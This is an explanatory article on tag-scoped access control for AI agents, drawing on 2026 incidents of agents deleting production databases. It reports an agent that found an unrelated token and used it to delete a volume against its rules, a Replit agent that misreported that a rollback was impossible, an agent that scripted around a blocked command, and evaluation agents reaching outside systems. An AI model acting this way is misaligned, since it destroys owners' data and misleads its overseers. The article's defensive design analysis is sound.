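# Tag-scoped access control for AI agents: using tags to decide which resources an agent can see and change

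## What tag-scoped access is and what it means to hide a resource

Tag-scoped access control limits which parts of a computer system a program may use. Administrators attach short markers, called tags, to servers, databases, files or household devices, and a rule gives the program access only to resources that carry a particular tag. This matters for AI agents because an agent with broad access can do serious damage, as one did in 2026 when it deleted a production database at the company PocketOS. The strictest form of the control also hides all other resources, so the agent cannot find out that they exist.

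### From tool call to resource

An agent is an AI model that acts on outside systems by calling tools. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe how a user states a task in ordinary language and the model completes it by calling tools in a loop. For example, if a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary, the agent might search the user's email, retrieve several messages and write the summary to local storage.

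A tool call is a short structured message that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. Many agents format these messages using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An example published with the July 2026 version of the standard calls a tool named "search" with the argument "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The model writes only the content of this message. Software around the model sends it to the service that controls the resource, along with a credential, which is a secret key or signed token that identifies the caller. The service first verifies the credential (authentication), then decides whether the caller may perform the operation on that resource (authorization). *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards agency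 NIST, strictly separates the two steps, and access control concerns only authorization. The user's instructions to the model normally never reach the service, so if the credential is valid for every database in an account, the service will delete whichever one the message names.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not an access rule

An operator can write "work only on the servers marked for you" into the agent's prompt, and the model will usually comply, but nothing outside the model checks its tool calls against that instruction. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites an agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to make no changes. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found that agentic systems only request, and never verify, 67% of the constraints that apply at the prompt stage. These included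 268 that ordinary code could have checked, such as the exact set of allowed names. Ordinary code could likewise check a list of permitted servers.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested how well models follow such requests under pressure. The experiment gave three models 200 tasks designed to draw them towards a forbidden tool. In one, a supposed chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. With no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the system prompt listed every permitted tool and prohibited all others, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a proxy (a program between the agent and the tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, the rate was zero for all three.

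The percentages need some caution because the set-up forced each model to call a tool rather than decline, and all three models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. A stronger model might do much better with the same prompt. The zero would hold for any model, because a model cannot select a tool from a list that does not contain it.

Prompts reduce risk but don't eliminate it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI, without direct internet access, got through a package mirror they were allowed to use and reached another company's production systems. The evaluation ran without the system prompts and other controls that OpenAI uses in production. According to the incident report, those controls can cut the measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate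 the remaining risk with a hypothetical guard that correctly denies 99% of unauthorized requests, where an attacker can search for inputs in the other 1%. *Subjects, Not Authors* therefore places enforcement at the "execution boundary", the point between the model's decision and its effect.

### Tags, selectors and scope

A service that enforces the rule itself needs a way to tell permitted resources from the rest, and tags provide one. A tag is a short name, or key, often with a value, such as env=production. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, calls its tags labels. According to Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors*, a resource can have many labels but only one value for each key, and users can add or change labels at any time. A value can be empty or have up to 63 characters. Many resources can share a label, unlike a resource name, which belongs to only one. Labels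 also have no direct meaning to the core system, and a tag restricts access only if a service checks it when deciding whether to allow a request.

A selector is a rule that picks out resources by their tags, for example "managed equals agent". The set that it picks out is the agent's scope. If R(t) is the set of all resources that exist at time t, the scope of an agent with selector s is

Scope(s, t) = { r in R(t) : the tags of r at time t satisfy s }

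The time belongs in the definition because the scope changes whenever somebody creates, deletes or retags a resource, even if nobody edits the rule.

Using tags in this way is a form of attribute-based access control. Hu and colleagues define this as granting or refusing requests by checking attributes of the caller and the resource, along with conditions such as the time of day, against a set of policies. In their example, a policy lets nurse practitioners in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients without naming any individual nurse or record.

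The following small system, with five resources and two possible selectors, shows how much depends on the wording of the rule.

| Resource | Tags | "managed equals agent" | "env is not production" |
|---|---|---|---|
| web-1 | managed=agent | in scope | in scope |
| web-2 | managed=agent | in scope | in scope |
| db-prod | env=production | out of scope | out of scope |
| cache-1 | none | out of scope | in scope |
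| test-1 | managed=Agent | out of scope | in scope |

Both selectors exclude the production database, but they differ on resources that lack a correct tag, so an operator who checked only the database would think them equally safe. "Managed equals agent" leaves out cache-1, which nobody has tagged, and test-1, where somebody typed a capital letter in the tag. Kubernetes accepts capitals in label values, so the mistyped tag produces no error, but a case-sensitive comparison finds no match. The agent then lacks access to a server it should have. This is a nuisance, but somebody will notice that the agent cannot do its work.

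"Env is not production" matches every resource except db-prod. In Kubernetes, the "not equal" operator matches resources that have a different value for the key and also resources that lack the key. Cache-1, web-1 and web-2 match only because they have no env tag. If an engineer creates a second production database and forgets to tag it, or tags it env=prod, it enters the agent's scope immediately and without warning. Requiring the key to be present as well ("env exists, and env is not production") excludes untagged resources, but in this system it leaves nothing in the agent's scope. Policy languages treat missing tags differently, so the same condition can produce different scopes on different platforms.

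The positive selector fits default deny, the rule that a system refuses anything not expressly allowed. One weakness is that anyone who can put managed=agent on db-prod can give the agent access to the database. If the agent can write that tag, it can widen its own scope. *Introduction to AWS Attribute-Based Access Control* (deGraaf, 2023) shows how a caller with loosely written tagging permissions can take control of other people's resources by retagging them. The agent must therefore not have permission to write the tag.

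### Tags compared with lists and roles

The older alternative is a list of names. Each resource has an access control list that records who may use it, or the agent's credential lists the servers the agent may touch. Lists are exact and easy to read, but they are static. Someone must edit the list when engineers add a server called web-3, and remember to remove the entry when access is no longer needed. Hu and colleagues note that users accumulate privileges over time when nobody removes old entries.

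Roles group permissions by job. An agent with the role "web maintainer" receives whatever that role allows, which saves work as long as the jobs are few and stable. When access depends on several conditions at once, administrators end up with many narrow roles that have few members each, a problem called role explosion. Hu and colleagues treat access control lists and roles as in some ways special cases of attribute-based control, with identity and role as their respective attributes.

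With tags, the engineer who creates web-3 marks it managed=agent and the existing rule covers it. But this moves part of the decision about access from the people who write policies to everyone who writes tags, and they may have been thinking about billing or tidiness. deGraaf finds tag-based policies easy to get wrong and thinks separate accounts for separate applications are usually safer and easier in a new system. In deGraaf's view, the best case for tags is in large, tangled accounts that would be hard to split up.

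A standing scope is also coarser than most tasks require. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs access to that issue and its comment box, but the user's next request will require different access. The service cannot predict these needs. A tag can set an outer limit on what the agent may ever access, but any finer limit has to come from another mechanism.

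### Blocked, unlisted, and indistinguishable from absent

Hu and colleagues include "discovering" among the operations that access control may govern, along with reading, editing and deleting. A rule can therefore restrict an agent's access to a resource at three levels of strictness.

A resource is blocked when the service refuses the agent's attempts to act on it. It is unlisted when it does not appear in the reply to a request for what exists. It is indistinguishable from absent when no request that the agent can make gets a different answer depending on whether the resource exists. Suppose that the agent has the selector "managed equals agent", and that no resource called db-none has ever existed:

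| The agent's request | Blocked only | Blocked and unlisted | Blocked and indistinguishable from absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all resources | all five names | web-1, web-2 | web-1, web-2 |
| Delete db-prod | "access denied" | "access denied" | "not found" |
| Delete db-none | "not found" | "not found" | "not found" |

In the middle column, db-prod is missing from the list, but the error message reveals that it exists. An agent can therefore guess names and compare the errors to learn which resources are real. The usual remedy is an opaque error, where the service gives the same reply whether a resource does not exist or the caller may not use it.

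Unlisting a tool and blocking calls to it need separate mechanisms, because an agent could otherwise still call an unlisted tool by name. Uppala's proxy filters the list of tools when the agent asks for it, then checks each call again when it arrives, since a model may invent a tool name or pick one up from text that an attacker has planted.

Unlisting tools also has its own effect on a model's behaviour. In a further experiment, Uppala let the models decline to call a tool and gave them requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. Qwen made no call in 35% of cases when the prompt only prohibited the other tools, and in 86% when the proxy hid them. Llama's rate rose from 13% to 29%, so it still called a permitted tool in most cases. Hiding resources reduces the number an agent can misuse, but the agent can still misuse those that remain in its scope.

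### The formal test

The strict condition can be written as a comparison of two worlds. Let W be a system that contains a resource r, and let W′ be the same system without r. The resource is indistinguishable from absent if, for every sequence of requests q₁, …, qₙ that the agent can make,

answers(W; q₁, …, qₙ) = answers(W′; q₁, …, qₙ)

"Answers" must include data, error texts, status codes and the time each reply takes. If a service takes longer to refuse a real name than an invented one, an agent can tell which names are real. Existence leakage is any reply, delay or side effect that reveals whether a hidden resource exists.

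The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for "every sequence". Suppose the agent may create databases and asks for one called db-prod. In W′ the request succeeds. In W the service would ordinarily reply that the name is taken, and rewording the error wouldn't help, because the agent could still tell failure from success. The service would have to generate names itself, for instance, or give the agent a separate set of names to use.

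The test descends from noninterference, a concept that Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced to state what a secure system must guarantee. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does, using a certain set of commands, affects what the second group can see. Let w be the full history of commands that users have given to a system. Let P(w) be the same history after striking out every command with which the engineers created, changed or deleted db-prod. The engineers do not interfere with the agent through those commands if, for every history w,

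output to the agent after w = output to the agent after P(w)

If db-prod did not exist at the start, nobody created it in the shortened history, and the only honest reply is that there is no such database. The equation requires the same reply after the real history. Goguen and Meseguer conclude the same about a file F, writing that the user "will always be told that F doesn't exist", whatever others have done to it. The two-world version extends the idea to resources that existed from the start.

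Goguen and Meseguer exclude, among other things, conclusions that a user draws from information the user is allowed to have. If a configuration file on web-1 mentions db-prod, the agent can read the name and reasonably infer that the database exists. The file could be identical whether or not the database exists, so reading it does not fail the test. Trying the address might fail it, because an agent that can run commands on web-1 can try to connect from there, and the result will depend on whether db-prod is running unless the network hides the database too.

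The test also covers only what the agent sees. A service that deleted db-prod on request and then answered "not found" in both worlds would pass it. Protecting the database also requires that nothing the agent does affects what the engineers see of db-prod. Noninterference can express this requirement by swapping the two groups. The last column of the table therefore combines concealment with blocking.

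### Capabilities and the confused deputy

With lists, roles or tags, an agent can name any resource in a request, whether or not it has permission to use it. The service must respond to a request that mentions "db-prod", and its response may reveal that the database exists. Capability systems replace separate names with capabilities, which are references that a program cannot forge and that both identify a resource and permit its use. An agent that holds only references to web-1 and web-2 cannot make a direct request about db-prod, so no error message has to hide the database. Side effects such as a shared storage limit could still reveal it.

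Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "No Designation Without Authority" and argue that no system of access control lists can have it. Lists and capabilities can record the same table of who may use what, but in operation a list needs a shared set of names by which callers refer to resources, and a capability does not. The paper disputes a widespread belief that the two differ only in how they record the table. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, have since proved that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

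Recent agent designs use the word "capability" more loosely. In *AgentCap* (2026), the agent proposes a tool call, and a policy engine issues a signed, short-lived "capability token" if the call passes a series of tests. The agent therefore names what it wants before it has a token for it. The token limits what the agent can do, but naming a resource is still separate from having permission to use it, and a refusal can still reveal information.

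The classic argument for joining them comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so the administrators had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

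Hardy finds no obvious line of code to blame. The compiler could not sensibly refuse to write to every file in SYSX, since some users might have legitimate reasons to write there, and a special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The problem was that the compiler acted with authority from both the user and the administrators, and could not indicate which authority it was using. With capabilities, the compiler would have held a reference to the statistics file, and the user would have passed it a reference to the debugging file. A user without a reference to the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

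The permission in this story resembles a scope because tag rules also grant access by group. The compiler needed only one file, but its permission covered a whole group, and it included the billing file only because that file was in the group.

The confused deputy problem is worse with agents than with compilers, because a compiler can be rewritten to fix it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no inherent boundary between instructions and data, so a sentence hidden in a document can redirect it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

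The tools that an agent calls can become deputies too. Suppose an agent with the selector "managed equals agent" uses a backup tool whose own credential is valid for every resource in the company. The agent asks the tool to restore an old copy over db-prod. The database service allows the write because it checks only the tool's credential, not the agent's selector. To prevent this, the tool must either pass on the agent's identity, so that the service can check the request against the agent's scope, or accept references instead of names. If the tool accepted only references, an agent with references only to web-1 and web-2 could not tell it to write to db-prod.

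## Production databases deleted by AI agents in 2026

In February and April 2026, AI coding agents deleted the live databases of two small organisations. Both owners published step-by-step accounts, as did the company that hosted one of the databases. The accounts are detailed enough to test whether a tag rule enforced by the hosting company would have prevented each loss.

### How an agent deleted the PocketOS database

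PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It ran this software on Railway, a hosting company, with a production environment for customers and a staging environment where developers test changes. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

On Friday 24 April, an agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging. Crane does not explain the mismatch further. The agent worked in the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files.

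To do this, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for PocketOS's services. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, which specified the volumeDelete operation and the identifier of one volume. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds and removed both the production database and its backups.

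Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's instructions discouraged one. The agent later quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Nothing outside the model enforced this rule, and its wording did not mention storage volumes, since Git is a program that tracks versions of code. The agent still described the deletion as a violation when Crane questioned it.

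The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This account is weak evidence of what happened, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without an accurate record of why it acted. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes an agent at the company Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025 and then told its user that a rollback was impossible, although the rollback worked.

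Railway's API makes it easy to commit the error that the agent described. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment. Deletion applies to the volume and all its data, and the agent's request had no field for the environment. Neither Crane nor Railway has established whether staging and production shared the volume or the agent used the wrong identifier.

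### What the token allowed

Crane wrote that Railway had no scoped tokens and that "every token is effectively root", with full administrative power. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says the company offered four kinds of credential and that Crane's token was the broadest. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

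Railway's *Public API* lists the same four kinds. One uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited permissions. The table shows how their limits apply to the PocketOS case.

| Credential | What it can reach | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | everything the user can reach | yes; the agent used one |
| Workspace token | every project in one workspace | yes, in the workspace that held production |
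| Project token for production | one environment of one project | probably |
| Project token for staging | one environment of one project | not if the volume belonged only to production |
| OAuth token | whatever the user approved | only with the necessary permission |

The third row weakens Railway's reply. If Crane's domains belonged to production services, the narrowest suitable token would have been a project token for production. A Railway user, 0xsikipon, says in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes. If this was already true in April, Crane could have chosen the right kind of token and still left one on disk that could delete the database.

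Crane was therefore wrong about tokens in general but right that none was limited to domain work. He wants providers to let customers restrict a token by operation, environment and resource. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, another customer, brezzy1337, asked Railway for read-only and create-only tokens. Railway currently lists no such limits for account, workspace or project tokens.

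### How Railway recovered the data and changed deletion

PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

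The customer got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane announced the recovery, and Abdelwahab confirms that the recovery was complete. Press reports from the first days described a permanent loss, but they were out of date within the week.

The two sides describe the backups differently. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that the backups were deleted with the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's web dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer at another site, but he does not specify which copy Railway used. On either account, PocketOS could not restore its recent data without Railway's help.

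When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion during that time. This delay would have helped, but it didn't apply to deletions through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records that the company extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the incident. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

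Another Railway customer had already lost data because of the missing delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reported that the customer had two volumes attached to one database and deleted the wrong one through the same API operation. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The post mentions no AI agent. Anyone who could send the request could make this mistake, though an agent could make it faster.

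A delay before permanent deletion helps only if the owner notices in time and the restoration works. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a user describes reattaching a volume of development data during the waiting period and still being unable to browse its contents. Even a reversible deletion can cause an outage, because a service may stop working as soon as it loses its volume.

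### Would a tag scope have saved PocketOS?

If Railway had enforced tag scopes and PocketOS had limited the agent's credential to staging resources tagged managed=agent, Railway would have refused a request made with that credential to delete the production volume.

The agent would still have deleted the database, because it used a different credential. Railway could not tell that an agent had sent the request, and Abdelwahab notes that the API treated the request like any command from a person or script. A scope on the agent's own credential limits the agent only if it cannot get another one. Hiding production from that credential would also have failed, because an account token can list everything its owner can reach.

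The domain token therefore needed its own scope. If PocketOS had tagged everything in production env=production and given the domain token the selector "env equals production", the volume would have been in scope and the deletion would have succeeded. A narrower selector, such as "purpose equals domains", would have excluded the volume as long as nobody put that tag on it. Limiting the token's operations would have been simpler, because a token that can only add and remove domains cannot delete a volume, however the volume is tagged.

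A volume shared between staging and production would create another difficulty, because a tag applies to the whole volume and no selector can permit deleting only the staging data. PocketOS would have had to keep the volume out of the agent's scope, even if that prevented some legitimate work in staging.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) identifies the token and the backups as two separate layers at which PocketOS's production boundary lacked technical enforcement. Tags could have fixed only the token layer. Even if every token had been correctly scoped, the agent could still have deleted a staging volume that nobody wanted to lose, and the backups would still have depended on the volume they were meant to protect.

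### Credentials that bypass a scope

The PocketOS agent got around a restriction by finding and using a credential that the restriction did not cover. Several other restrictions in Railway's system can be avoided the same way. When brezzy1337 reported that a token could create services but not delete them, a Railway employee explained that the refusal came from a check on OAuth permissions. Personal API tokens, he wrote, "bypass that check entirely". Limiting an agent's OAuth permissions would therefore do little if the agent could find a personal token in a file it could read.

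The same gap affects what people can see. Railway's access groups feature controls which workspace members can use which projects. When it is on, a new project is at first visible only to its creator and the workspace's administrators. But a workspace token gives access to every project even with the feature on, and Railway advises customers to treat one as equivalent to administrator access. An agent run by a member could therefore be unable to find a project through the member's own login but find it with a workspace token.

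Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which workspaces and projects to share. The server can restrict only the calls that pass through it. A coding agent that can also read files and run commands can send a request directly to the API, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in arguing that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

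Narrow credentials can also lead people to use broad ones. 0xsikipon found that a project token could delete a volume but not rename it. The request to rename a volume contains no environment, so Railway cannot check it against the token's scope and refuses it, which is correct under default deny. The only workaround, according to 0xsikipon, is a workspace or account token. An engineer who needs to rename one volume therefore ends up storing a credential that can delete far more.

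A later attack on Railway also involved a credential that could do more than it was meant to, this time inside the provider. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker stole the credential from Railway's build servers on 20 October. Railway meant it only for tasks needed to complete builds, which turn customers' code into running software. But an internal scheduling system accepted it as a trusted client, which let the attacker read records of other builds, including some of their secret settings. After further exploits, the attacker decrypted settings from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway then invalidated every user session and token.

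An organisation has to know which credentials exist before it can limit them. Until November 2026, only the person who created a Railway workspace token could see or revoke it. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that administrators could review all workspace tokens.

Stray credentials are common beyond Railway. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. The paper calls such credentials "ambient" because the agent, and any program it starts, can read them and use them from anywhere. A tag scope can limit an agent only if the operator runs the agent where it cannot read any credential with a wider scope than its own.

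### How DataTalks.Club lost its course platform

The February incident involved Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data engineering courses. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, traces the loss to a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable.

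The platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from a written description and records them in a state file. Before making changes, Terraform compares the description with the state file. If the file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the description as not yet created.

Grigorev wanted to move a second project's website to AWS. He added it to his existing Terraform setup so that both projects could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, recommended keeping the projects separate, but he overruled it.

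At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev had the agent run Terraform on a new laptop. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform began duplicating existing infrastructure. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission checks, so it was applying the plan while he was still reading it. He stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some of the duplicates.

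He then asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to the interview, he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder, with its state file, to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archived folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which recorded the production platform.

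The agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates one at a time and proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything recorded in the state file. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let it proceed. The command removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the course platform. AWS deleted the automatic snapshots along with the database.

To get a quick response from AWS support, Grigorev had to buy a plan that added about 10% to his bill. Support found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

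Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop that confused the automation about what was safe to delete. This account combines two errors. The missing state file led Terraform to build duplicates, but Terraform deleted production only because the agent had put the old state file back. With only the state file from the interrupted run, the same command would not have deleted production, because that file had no record of it.

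### Would a tag scope have saved the course platform?

The state file acted as a scope because it determined which resources "terraform destroy" would delete. When the agent replaced the file, the scope changed from a set of duplicates to the whole production platform without anyone editing a rule. AWS had no rule of its own to check the file against.

A tag rule at AWS could have blocked the deletion. Terraform deletes resources by sending AWS separate requests, and AWS allows or refuses each one. If the agent's credential had permitted deletion only for resources tagged managed=agent, and production had lacked that tag, AWS would have refused to delete the database whatever the state file contained. Neither account of this incident mentions the agent looking for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did, so restricting the credential it was using would probably have been enough.

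Tagging the duplicates so that the agent could delete only them would have been difficult, because Terraform normally takes a resource's tags from the same description as its other settings. A duplicate built from the production database's description would have had the same tags as the original. If both were tagged env=production, a rule against deleting production resources would have protected the original but also stopped the agent from removing the copy. If both were tagged managed=agent, a rule letting the agent delete resources with that tag would have let it delete both. A tag that distinguished them would have to come from another source, such as a record of which credential created each resource.

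Grigorev wanted the new website and the course platform to share the private network, so the agent needed permission to connect new resources to the network but not to delete it. As with the domain token at PocketOS, this means limiting which operations the agent can perform as well as which resources it can access.

Even a perfect scope would not have prevented the duplicates, because creating a resource does not require access to the existing one, and Terraform would still have lacked the state file. Hiding production from the agent might have caused the same mistake again. When AWS returns "not found" for a resource in the state file, Terraform ordinarily treats it as deleted and plans to create a replacement. An agent whose credential could not see the production platform could therefore have built another copy of it, even with the correct state file.

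If AWS had responded that the agent lacked permission to delete the production database, Grigorev would have learned that the command was aimed at production. A "not found" error would have protected the database equally well but would not have warned him. Hiding resources from an agent also withholds information from the person supervising it, unless the provider separately reports refused attempts to that person.

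To address both errors, Grigorev moved the state file to shared storage, so that Terraform can still find it when he changes laptops, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control and tests every night that they can be restored. After the incident, he stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

He later put the two projects in separate Terraform setups but kept them in one AWS account, because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. For a larger team, he would use separate accounts for development and production. He is sceptical of filters that block particular commands, and recounts a post about an agent that could not run a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. He thinks an agent should have no way to reach the production database.

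### Too much reach and too little knowledge

The PocketOS agent had too much access. It could write a valid request, and a token intended for web addresses let it delete a database. In the DataTalks.Club case, Terraform initially had no record of production and built copies of it. The agent then ran a destructive command without identifying what the restored record contained.

Each agent also had some of the other's problem. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed which environment its request would affect, and Grigorev's agent had more access than it needed to delete duplicates. But the two problems need different remedies. Narrower access limits the damage from a wrong belief without correcting the belief. A current and complete inventory corrects it, but does little to stop an agent that has decided to delete one thing to fix another.

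The strictest form of tag-scoped access can also hide resources that an agent needs to know about. For example, an agent that cannot see an existing network may build a second one. One compromise is to let the agent see that shared resources exist but not change them, and to hide resources irrelevant to its work. This requires separate rules for listing resources and for acting on them.

A third deletion combined both faults. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), based on one developer's Reddit post, records that on 28 July a Claude Opus 5 agent wiped a live database hosted by Supabase. The developer had given the agent access to production. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that can use a disposable "shadow" database for comparisons. It gave Prisma the production address as the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer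 later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The command that caused this loss was "prisma migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. A filter for words such as "delete" or "destroy" would have missed it. A rule that kept production out of the agent's scope would have stopped it, but the developer had deliberately given the agent that access and would have had to be willing to withhold it.

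The rule would also have had to cover the kind of request that was made. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* places the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions in the platform and infrastructure layer, where requests to remove a whole volume or database go to the provider. Prisma instead sent commands to the database itself. If the provider checks a tag only when someone asks to delete a database, the tag can't stop a program that has already logged in from deleting the tables inside. To prevent this, the operator must also keep the database's address and password from the agent, or have the network or the database refuse the connection.

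Agents can have this kind of access for a long time without causing harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who ran coding agents without approval prompts on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. The tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so the organisation did not class the deletions as security incidents. The same access would have let the agents delete the wrong table.

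## Amazon Web Services: untagged servers are blocked but still listed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the DataTalks.Club database, can allow or refuse a request based on a resource's tags. It can do this for requests to stop or delete a server, for example, but not for requests to list servers. An agent allowed to list the servers it manages can therefore also see every other server in the same account and region.

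The servers are virtual machines, which AWS calls instances and rents out through Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). A separate system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), controls who can do what to them.

### One request to stop a server

Suppose that the five resources in the earlier example (web-1, web-2, db-prod, cache-1 and test-1) are all EC2 instances, and that an operator wants an agent to stop only those tagged managed=agent. The operator creates an IAM role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily, and attaches a policy with two statements:

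```
[
  { "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:StopInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/managed": "agent" } } },
  { "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:DescribeInstances",
    "Resource": "*" }
]
```

The first statement allows the agent to stop any instance whose "managed" tag has the value "agent". The second allows it to list instances. The policy follows the pattern of an AWS example that lets employees start and stop only the instances whose Owner tag is set to their user name.

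A request to stop web-1 goes through five steps:

1. The program that runs the agent asks AWS for permission to assume the role. It receives temporary credentials, which might last an hour. The period in which it uses them is a session.
2. The model produces a tool call to stop web-1. The program turns this into a StopInstances request, which gives the server's identifier (such as i-1234567890abcdef0), and signs it with the credentials.
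3. AWS checks the signature and gathers the facts of the request: the role, the operation, the instance and the instance's tags. AWS calls these facts the request context.
4. IAM compares the policy with the context. The "managed" tag has the value "agent", so the condition is true and the first statement allows the request.
5. EC2 stops the server.

If the agent tries to stop db-prod, the context contains env=production but no "managed" tag. The condition is false and no other statement allows StopInstances, so IAM refuses the request by default. IAM would do the same if the model had confused two servers or followed an instruction hidden in a document.

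Tag conditions do not work for every service or operation, so an operator has to check each one. AWS warns against using a role's tags to control who can pass that role to a service, because the results are unreliable. This matters if the agent is allowed to launch servers, because an agent that can attach a powerful role to a new server and run commands on it gains the role's permissions.

### Why the agent still sees db-prod

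The policy's second statement has no tag condition because it covers EC2's listing operations, whose names all begin with "Describe". According to AWS's *Control access to EC2 resources using resource tags*, these operations do not support permissions for individual resources, so they need a separate statement without conditions. AWS's *Example policies to control access to the Amazon EC2 console* states that operators therefore "cannot control which individual resources users can view".

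A StopInstances request names a server, so IAM can check that server's tags before deciding. For DescribeInstances, IAM allows or denies the whole request, and the context contains no resource tags, so the agent can see either all the servers or none of them. If an operator adds the tag condition anyway, the agent cannot list anything, not even web-1 and web-2, because IAM compares "agent" with a tag that is missing from the context.

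DescribeInstances also returns each server's tags, so the agent learns that db-prod exists, that it is a production server, and anything else engineers have written in its tags. DescribeInstances accepts a filter such as "only servers tagged managed=agent", but the caller chooses whether to use it, so it does not restrict the agent.

In this set-up, the agent cannot shut down db-prod but can still see it when it lists servers. An operator who wants to hide the names and purposes of other systems from an agent that reads untrusted documents would need further restrictions.

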